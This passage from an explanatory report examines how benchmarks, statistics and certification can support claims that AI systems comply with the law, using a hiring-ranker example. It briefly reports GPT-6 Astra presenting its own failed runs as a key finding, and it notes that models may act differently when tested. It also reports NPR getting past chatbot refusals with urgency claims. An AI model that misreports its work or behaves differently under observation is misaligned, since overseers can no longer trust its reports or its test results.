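A benchmark score can prove compliance if the rule names the test and the pass mark, as drink-driving laws do for breath tests. Rules on AI rarely do this. New York City prescribes how to calculate the impact ratio but sets no pass mark, and the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without naming a test. A supplier whose ranking system agrees with recruiters 87% of the time has evidence, but still has to argue that this evidence shows compliance.

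### Building, running and scoring a benchmark

Benchmark makers choose a property to measure, collect tasks that call for it, and decide what counts as a right answer. One example is SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of whether a model can repair software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes from a real fault that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must repair the fault. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. The model passes only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500.

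A benchmark score depends partly on how the test is run. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the group's set-up. Epoch AI gives the model written instructions, tools for editing files and running commands, and a limit on how much text it can read and write. It blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its tools and limits and retested the main models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models hadn't changed. A score quoted by a supplier is therefore incomplete without a description of the set-up.

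The scoring rule matters just as much. The employer in the running example interviewed 200 of its 4,000 applicants last year. If recruiters sorted the supplier's 1,000 test applications equally strictly, a program that rejected everybody would agree with them 95% of the time and beat the ranking system by eight points. Counting how many of the recruiters' choices also came near the top of the system's ranking would be more informative. Before accepting any accuracy figure, a buyer should ask what a trivial program would have scored.

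### From a score to "appropriate accuracy"

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, the supplier's instructions for use must name the metric behind their accuracy figures. The article also requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks. It doesn't specify which metric to use, how many applications to test, where they should come from, or what result is good enough. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary, as is its risk management framework, which lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

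Some of this vagueness is justified. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They want general standards to specify how to measure a property and sector-specific standards to set the thresholds. For example, a standard for clinical tools could set the minimum share of sick patients that a system must detect, and one for hiring could limit the share of well-qualified applicants that a system may overlook. This division seems right, but suppliers of hiring tools will choose their own thresholds until a hiring standard is written.

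The supplier's argument from its score to the law has several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| To claim that | The supplier has to show that |
|---|---|
| The system scored 87% | It tested this version, with these settings, and counted correctly |
| It would score about the same on similar applications | The 1,000 test applications are a fair and large enough sample |
| It is good at judging applicants | Agreement with recruiters is a sign of good judgement |
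| It will work for this employer | The employer's jobs, applicants and cut-off resemble those in the test |
| Its accuracy is "appropriate" | The remaining errors are acceptable, given whom they harm and how badly |

Running the benchmark shows only that the system scored 87%. Statistics can support the claim about similar applications, but whether the remaining errors are acceptable is a legal and moral judgement that no calculation can settle.

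### How much of a score is luck?

Suppose a contract requires 88% accuracy and a system gets 450 of 500 questions right. Its score is 90%, but another 500 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that difference:

Standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions) = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

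The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 87.4% to 92.6%. Since 88% is inside that range, the result doesn't clearly show that the system meets the contract. The system would have needed 453 correct answers, or the same 90% on about 865 questions, to put the whole interval above 88%. A one-sided limit is arguably fairer, because the customer only minds if the accuracy is too low, but that limit is 87.8%, still just below 88%.

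The contract should therefore say whether the score or the lower end of the interval has to reach 88%. If only the score matters, a system whose true accuracy is 87% will pass a 500-question test more than a quarter of the time. If the supplier may try again once with fresh questions, the chance of passing rises to nearly a half.

The ranking system's 87% on 1,000 applications is fairly precise for applicants as a whole, with an interval of about 85% to 89%. But the groups of most concern in the risk assessment often have the least data. If only 60 of the applicants were returning from a career break, a score of 87% for that group would have an interval of roughly 78% to 96%, which is too wide to be much use.

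Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent random draws from everything the system will face. Suppose the 500 questions come in 100 sets of five, with each set about one document. If the model always gets a whole set right or wrong, the test effectively contains only 100 independent questions, and the interval for a score of 90% widens to between 84% and 96%. Similarly, 1,000 applications from three employers provide less evidence about how the system will perform for another employer than 1,000 applications from fifty.

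These calculations take minutes, but most benchmark papers omit them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require confidence intervals for measurements that matter for safety. An authority that reads technical documentation could ask for these intervals without waiting for a standard.

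### Does the test measure the right thing?

A larger sample can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues mainly studied construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that appeared to involve benchmarks of language models. A language model screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what property it was supposed to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and what evidence its makers gave that the tasks measured the property.

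About 78% of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common for words like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took their tasks only from data that was easy to get. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, which means evidence that the score measures the property it is named for.

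These percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a major conference. Still, the results are discouraging for suppliers that write their own tests, because the average company's test is probably no better documented than a peer-reviewed benchmark.

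Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger ones. Their review is fairly favourable to GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, as a test of school mathematics. Problems arise when people treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

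Psychologists have a method for this problem that would suit the ranking system. A valid test should agree with other measures of the same property (*convergent validity*) and should not track unrelated ones (*discriminant validity*). The employer could compare the scores of the people it hired with their later performance reviews, and then with the length of their CVs. If the scores follow CV length more closely than performance, the system is mostly measuring how much people write. The comparison would cover only those hired, and managers' reviews can be biased, but it would reveal more about what the system measures than another thousand comparisons with recruiters.

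### High scores and real work

A model can lead the benchmarks and still fall short of an employer's standard on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI and judged the results by the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

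A combined index can also hide differences between benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the scores of two slightly earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software. A company that chose a model for writing code by its overall score would have picked the weaker one for that purpose.

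In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each piece of work from an earlier round of tasks on the share of requirements it met. They found that the best models averaged 65%, but warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the work was done, since any of these pieces would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic grader that checked only whether the report contained a clear finding would have given it credit.

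The October round used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and if the November round was about as small, other tasks could well have produced a different result. The standard was also one research organisation's own. But an employer needs something close to that, a test of its own work by its own standard. An employer that had two recruiters blindly assess 200 of its applications, and compared their choices with the ranking system's, would learn more about its own risk than it would from any public index.

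Tests built on real work are also becoming easier to find. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI output with a paid professional's work on the same freelance project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system at the benchmark's release. Human grading is slow and expensive, so tests like this are better suited to occasional checks than to testing every new version.

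### Why SWE-bench Verified had to go

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws. Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One required a new function named "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the fault with a function of any other name would fail. Other tests checked for work beyond what was described. For example, one description covered one fault while its tests covered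 three. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code every time but couldn't guess the hidden details might score only about 84%.

Some models had been trained on the answers. This is called *contamination*, and it is hard to avoid when the problems and their solutions are on the public internet, where developers collect training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out, and correctly identified roughly which later release had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to probe for memorised answers. Given little more than a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code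 word for word.

The evidence is persuasive, partly because OpenAI was criticising its own benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score. Bad tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and we can't assume that these effects cancel out. Three engineers had checked every problem in 2024, and Epoch AI had previously put the error rate at 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart report that in its latest batch of reviews, Epoch AI rated three benchmarks "Flawed" and one "Verified", and found too little information to judge four others.

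Writing a specific benchmark into law is risky. If legislators had required a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified in 2024, by 2026 the rule would have rewarded developers whose training data included the answers, and a regulation can take years to amend. A law could instead require a current test from a body with the power to replace it, and that body should keep some questions secret. Outsiders can't check secret questions, however, and outside scrutiny of public questions exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Letting a few independent reviewers see the secret set, and publishing each set once it is retired, would solve most of that problem.

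### Choosing which score to publish

Even a sound, uncontaminated test can mislead if a developer runs it many times and reports only the best result. If 27 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each is tested on its own random set of 500 questions, the best score will average about 92.7% by luck alone. The 95% confidence interval for that score would run from about 90.4% to 95.0%, entirely above the true accuracy, so a reader who checked the statistics would be confident that the model was better than it is.

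Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

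The large companies also got more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all user questions and votes, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared about 30%. Such data is useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may be real improvement at answering people's questions, but Singh and colleagues think it mostly reflects fitting to the Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models fitted too closely to the leaderboard's popular formats and topics.

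The leaderboard's operators replied that any provider could submit models, that a company that submitted more was not unfairly favoured, and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, as the paper discloses. The operators have a point about unreleased models, but the statistical objection still stands. They could publish how many versions each company tested, without revealing any scores, so that readers could allow for luck. Singh and colleagues go further and want every submitted result published permanently, with a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time.

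A supplier filing technical documentation under the AI Act can make the same selection in private, where no researcher will count the attempts. Article 9 gives some protection by requiring the supplier to fix metrics and thresholds in advance. An auditor should ask for the log of every test run, rather than the report of the final one, and check that the supplier fixed the metric before it saw any results. The supplier should also keep one set of applications for a single final test, because a set that its engineers have used to choose between versions no longer gives an unbiased score.

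### Can a legal duty become a test suite?

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to translate the whole AI Act into tests for language models. For each of the six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, such as transparency and non-discrimination, they collected the related duties in the Act, restated them as technical requirements, and matched each requirement with existing benchmarks where they could. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models and converted every result to a score between 0 and 1.

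The twelve models' overall scores ranged from 0.72 for two small models to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores matter less now than what happened when Guldimann and colleagues tried to turn each duty into a test.

| Subject in the Act | Test | Scores | How well the test fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 74 situations in which the model should deny being human | 0.36 to 1.00 | Well, though a notice on the screen could also meet the duty |
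| Avoiding discrimination | Whether a person's sex changes the model's judgement of their income; whether its recommendations differ between groups | 0.37 to 0.63 | Partly, because the tasks aren't hiring tasks |
| Respecting copyright | Whether the model continues passages from certain well-known books | 0.98 to 1.00 | Poorly, because it misses all other works |
| Protecting personal data | Whether the model reveals details such as a named person's email address | 1 for every model | Poorly, without access to the training data |
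| Marking AI-generated text | Whether software can detect a hidden mark in the text | 0 for every model | Well, but no model had such a mark |
| Explaining outputs | None | None | No adequate test exists |

Every model got full marks on personal data because the test couldn't detect memorised data in any of them. Guldimann and colleagues say this, but they still included the perfect scores in the averages. All 12 models scored 0.99 or 1.00 for privacy and data, while none scored above 0.68 for fairness. A reader who saw only GPT-4 Turbo's average of 0.84 would not know that part of it came from tests that almost no model could fail. Averaging is also wrong in principle for proving compliance, because a company can't make up for unlawful discrimination with excellent privacy.

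Translating the Act into benchmarks sometimes changes the duty. On copyright, the Act requires the developer to have a policy for complying with the law. Testing whether a model repeats books can't show whether the developer has such a policy, because the model could pass without one or fail despite a careful one. Guldimann and colleagues also list "corrigibility" as a requirement they couldn't test. But the passage they cite, in Article 7, puts a duty on the Commission rather than the developer. When the Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, it must consider whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome. Engineers can easily make mistakes like this when they look for measurable properties in a legal text, so lawyers should check a suite built this way before anyone relies on it.

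Guldimann and colleagues derived no test for human oversight, because it depends on the people and the system around the model. For the ranking system, oversight depends on whether a recruiter has the time and authority to overrule a score. They also judged that no popular model at the time complied even with the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training and data. An assessor could establish that by reading documents, without running a benchmark.

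According to the project's paper, its scores can't be converted into a verdict on compliance until official standards exist. The project is most useful for showing where tests are missing. It also gives developers a cheap way to find weaknesses that tests of general ability miss. For example, Qwen1.5-72B did well on general ability but scored lowest of the 12 models tested at judging how likely its own answers were to be right, which matters to anyone deciding when to overrule it.

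MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, launched a narrower benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts and awards one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". The prompts cover 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, but not unfair ranking of job applicants. The top grade requires an extremely low rate of unsafe answers, while the others depend on how the chatbot compares with reference models. A "Good" grade means that the chatbot is about as safe as those models were. This is useful to a buyer, but it has no legal meaning unless someone decides that the reference models were safe enough.

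### What a score can support

Scores are most useful for comparing systems, because much of the uncertainty disappears when two systems answer the same questions. Suppose the supplier tests a new version of its model on the 500 applications it used for the old one, and accuracy falls from 92% to 90%. If we treat the two scores as independent, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. But suppose the versions disagree about only 20 applications, and the old one was right on 15 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The supplier has good reason to stop the release and look at those 15 applications. This is called *regression testing*, and it doesn't need a perfect benchmark, because many of the test's faults affect both versions in the same way.

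A score can also expose a gross failure. If a system gets 60% on a 500-question test with a pass mark of 88%, its confidence interval is about 56% to 64%, so sampling error can't explain the shortfall. The supplier could still show that the test was faulty, as about 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified were, but it would have to identify the bad questions. A terrible score is therefore much stronger evidence against compliance than a good score is for it, because a good score doesn't show how the system performs on anything the test didn't cover. Anyone who relies on a good score also has to consider how rare a failure the test can rule out, and whether the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

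To support a claim about "appropriate" accuracy, the supplier should report figures that an authority can question. It might state that it drew 2,000 applications at random from those that 14 customers received in 2026, that two recruiters independently agreed on 370 people worth interviewing, and that version 4.2 of the system ranked 300 of them (81%, with an interval of 77% to 85%) in its top fifth. It would also report the same figure for women, for people with career gaps and for any other group at risk, along with the number of versions it tested. The authority could then ask whether the 70 good applicants whom the system ranked too low had anything in common.

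## Can an assessment stay valid when the system varies and changes?

The supplier's figures describe version 4.2 of the ranking system, but customers may be using version 4.5 by the time an authority reads the figures. An assessment can stay valid through such changes if the supplier limits the system to a narrow use, decides in advance which changes need new evidence, and checks how the system performs in real recruitment. This is much harder for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses.

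### The argument against certifying AI

Product certifiers normally compare a product with its specification, test a few units, and infer that the rest will behave the same way. A sceptic can object to each of these steps when the product is a machine-learning system.

A learned component has no full specification. *SoK* (2026), a study of how laboratories certify security products, explains that a normal requirement is a list, for example of the versions and key sizes a product supports, and the laboratory tests the entries one at a time. No such list exists for a learned component, and it is unclear what a requirement for one should state.

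Outputs also vary, partly because language models usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same application might score 71 on Monday and 74 on Tuesday. Outputs can vary even without that randomness. A computer that serves many customers processes their requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly changes how the computer rounds its arithmetic. If two words are almost tied, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) found that regrouping the requests sent to an unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of its replies in open-ended chat.

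Behaviour also depends on the setting. Before the US elections of November 2026, the American broadcaster NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five declined at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates for a liberal voter and for a conservative one. A certifier who asked each chatbot only once would have recorded five refusals.

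Suppliers update AI systems far more often than manufacturers redesign lifts. If a supplier releases 40 versions a year, a test of one version covers about nine days of use.

Aviation specialists certify software more strictly than almost anyone, and they face the same problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and from the code back to the requirement. A neural network has no such code, and an aviation report quoted in the paper describes the link between requirements and implementation in these networks as "statistical rather than deterministic".

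### What engineers can prove about ordinary software

Engineers can sometimes prove that a particular kind of fault will never occur in conventional software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

Programmers already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into mathematical claims about the compiled programs. Each claim is that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof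 checker Rocq confirmed them. Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

The proofs hold for a simplified model of one type of computer running Linux, and the libraries may have other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a proof checker can't detect whether the engineer proved the right thing. In their example, a program had to translate a deliberately false statement into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The program restricted x to natural numbers without flagging the change. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement could be proved even though the original was false. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their example is easy to check.

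The supplier of the ranking system could use proofs like these for the ordinary code around the model. It could prove that the CV reader never crashes, or that the program always deletes the applicant's name before passing the application to the model. It couldn't prove that the model ranks good applicants highly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a good applicant. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares such software to a car. Engineers can specify the engine precisely, but they have no formula for a good seat.

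However, the sceptic's contrast with ordinary software is easy to exaggerate, because most programs have no such proofs. The best-known exception, an operating system core called seL4, has only about 8,700 lines of code, and experts needed years to specify it. Companies sell, and certifiers approve, much conventional software based on tests alone.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose the supplier tests 3,000 applications to see whether the system garbles any of them, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

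(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

The true failure rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer, and the table applies this shortcut to other sample sizes.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
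|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit takes many more tests, and the checking time grows with them. If a person needs two minutes to check each result, 3,000 tests take 100 hours and three million take 100,000 hours, more than 50 years of full-time work. Automatic grading takes far less human time, but the grader's error rate would have to be well below the failure rate it is supposed to detect.

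Unlike the sampling error of a benchmark score, this calculation concerns failures that never appeared in the test. It holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test applications had two-column CVs. With no failures among those 30, the upper limit on the failure rate for two-column CVs is about 9.5%. If a new customer works in a field where a fifth of applicants use two columns, the overall failure rate could be nearly 2%, or about 19,000 in a million, without contradicting the test.

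Random sampling from real use helps, but it can miss rare but important requests. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that requests for advice on how to vote appeared in about 0.01% of a week's US conversations with Claude. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have about a 74% chance of containing none. The tester therefore has to think of such requests in advance and add them deliberately.

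*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) constructs an extreme case of the problem, a series of systems that each pass every test in a growing set and fail just outside it. The paper doesn't suggest that this is likely to happen by accident, but an attacker looks for exactly the inputs that testers left out. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a clean result can overstate how safely they behave in real use.

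### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is easy to miss because the model stays the same while the prompts, filters, tools or routing around it change. Suppose the ranking system uses a language model, and a customer asks the supplier to favour applicants who can start soon. An engineer adds one sentence to the prompt, and applicants on parental leave or with long notice periods now score lower. The model's version number still matches the one on the test report, so comparing the two would not reveal the change.

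Tests of chatbots on voting questions led to a dispute over a similar mismatch. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated.

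Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit said it had checked internally and found that the interface and the website gave comparable answers. If so, any missing safeguards made little difference to these questions. Otherwise, the one-in-three figure partly describes a version of Claude that ordinary voters don't use, though it would still matter to a company building a voting guide through the developer interface.

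Anthropic also said that it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice. Even a perfect test of the website before that change might not describe how Claude behaves there after it. A system that stays the same can also go out of date, because election authorities change deadlines and a model trained earlier may still give the old ones.

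An assessor can prevent some of this confusion by testing the system through the same route as its users and recording the date, model version, instructions, filters and tools. The supplier can then calculate a digital fingerprint of all the system's files, and the fingerprint will change if anyone edits a single character. This won't work for a model rented on another company's computers, because the supplier can't see the files. Instead, the supplier can send the same 500 applications every night and investigate if more scores change than usual. It first has to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

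### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, an unplanned change after release that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The supplier doesn't need a new assessment to correct a spelling mistake on the recruiter's screen, but it does if it starts selling the ranking system to choose which employees to make redundant, because that changes the intended purpose. Most updates fall between these cases. Retraining the model on last year's applications might improve average accuracy but also widen the gap between men and women, and the supplier won't know whether compliance is affected until it has done much of the testing that a new assessment would require.

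The EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a change to such a system doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The paper adds that the draft of EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard, let providers treat such changes as planned maintenance if they specified them and the expected performance in advance.

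The exception is sensible, because without it a system that learns every week would need an assessment every week. But a plan could be so broad that it covers almost any change, such as "We will retrain the model regularly to improve it." A useful plan would state that the supplier will retrain every three months on applications for the same kinds of job, keep at least 80% of recruiter-recommended applicants in the top fifth, and stop the release if that figure falls by more than two points for any group. The Act requires a detailed description but sets no limits like these.

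For hiring systems, the supplier also decides whether a modification is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment itself. It has an incentive to conclude that each update is minor. Many minor updates can add up to a very different system, so an authority should compare the current version with the one originally assessed as well as with the previous one.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for a clearer rule for updates and suggests starting from the Commission's guidance on general-purpose models. Under that guidance, a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed, because training that uses little of it can still change many answers. The paper rightly proposes that the rule also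 cover changes in behaviour.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar exception, under which it reviews planned changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan goes through the normal procedure.

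Suppose a program marks possible tumours on lung scans. The manufacturer might plan to retrain it for two more brands of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 94% of the tumours in a set of scans kept out of training, and to perform no worse than the old version for any age group. The plan wouldn't allow the manufacturer to extend the program to children, because the original evidence came from adults.

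The main advantage over the EU's rule for hiring systems is that someone other than the manufacturer reads the plan before the product goes on sale and can reject vague promises. The tumour program also has a relatively clear test, because a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether the patient had cancer. The employer has no equally clear test for the applicants it rejects. A hospital still has to notice and report when an update makes the program worse. Counting recalls would be only a rough check on the plans, because a manufacturer may recall a device for a fault unrelated to its model.

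### Do planned updates stay within their plans?

Both exceptions depend on the assumption that an update changes only what its developer meant to change. Usama and Qadir tested this assumption on language models and found that it was often false.

In this method, the developer declares which inputs the update is supposed to affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can rewrite it later. The developer then trains the update and runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. Every decision that changes outside the declared area counts as *leakage*. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because the method only compares the two versions.

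Usama and Qadir applied this to models of various sizes, mainly using 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. When an update used a common low-cost training method to teach a model a subject or a policy, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed were in the area the developer had declared it planned to change.

Average scores can almost completely hide changes in individual answers. After a medical update to one model, accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of the answers in those subjects had switched between right and wrong. In every thousand answers, roughly 44 became right and 33 became wrong. This update would have satisfied a change plan that requires only stable average accuracy. Similarly, an update intended to change how a hiring system handles nurses' applications could also change how it ranks engineers, even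 if the supplier's overall score improved.

Usama and Qadir also found a remedy, which is to train the new version during the update to reproduce the old version's decisions on a range of ordinary inputs, in the format users will send. Many updates trained this way could be shown to change no more than 5% of decisions outside the declared area, although one of the two main models lost part of a small gain on medical questions.

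Proving this took between a few hundred and a few thousand inputs, partly because the tester checks the results repeatedly. If a tester fixes the sample size in advance and sees no changes, 59 inputs are enough to put the 95% upper limit on the rate of changes below 5%. But a tester who checks the result after every input, and stops as soon as it is good enough, has more chances to pass a bad update by luck. The method corrects for this, so its formula requires nearly 160 inputs without a change to reach the same limit.

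The results don't support relaxed rules for chatbots. In open-ended chat, where even the unchanged model often gave different answers, no update qualified. The 5% limit may also be too loose for some uses. If an update changed 5% of the employer's 4,000 decisions, those 200 changes could replace half of the 200 people it interviews, since each replacement changes two decisions. Because the method doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad, the supplier would still need to test the effects on applicants.

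### Certificates with expiry conditions

A certificate can expire on a set date or when a specified condition changes. New York City's bias audits are valid for a year and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates normally for three, even if the software changes in that time. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes in a way that matters, the certificate would be marked as under review or downgraded until someone has assessed the change.

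One proposal is to match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use software to monitor the settings and the model's behaviour continuously. Aviation already has a version of this. An organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

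For the ranking system, the conditions might be that the supplier hasn't changed the model or its instructions, that the employer still interviews roughly the top 5%, and that no more than a fifth of applications are in a language the test didn't cover. The employer can check the last two itself.

The hard part is deciding which changes require a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed what should trigger recertification, such as how much a model's abilities must increase. If every edit suspends the certificate, customers will learn to ignore suspensions, and the supplier may put off security fixes. Gradual drift will go unnoticed if only dramatic changes count. A reasonable compromise would allow small changes that pass an automatic test, but require a person to examine the system once the total change reaches a set limit. The supplier would also have to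 report changes honestly or give the auditor a way to detect them.

### What continuous monitoring can detect

Monitoring can reveal problems that no test anticipated, because it uses real applicants, but it is slow to detect rare ones. Suppose the system garbles 1% of applications, an update doubles this to 2%, and the employer receives 1,000 applications per quarter. The employer would expect about 10 garbled applications in a normal quarter and 20 in a quarter after the update. If it investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of normal quarters and about an 84% chance of noticing the doubling after one quarter. By then, the system will have garbled about 20 applications, and the supplier may have released ten more versions.

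The provider could find the problem much sooner by combining data from its customers. If 14 employers of this size shared their error counts, the provider would have data on 1,000 applications in about a week. This is a good reason to put the main duty to monitor on the provider, as the AI Act does, and to have the employer's contract require both sides to share data.

The calculation also assumes that someone recognises each failure by comparing every application with the text the model received, which few employers will do. Software can easily track crashes, response times and the share of applicants above the cut-off, but it can't count good candidates whom nobody interviewed. For those, the employer needs a deliberate check, such as interviewing a random sample of low-scoring applicants.

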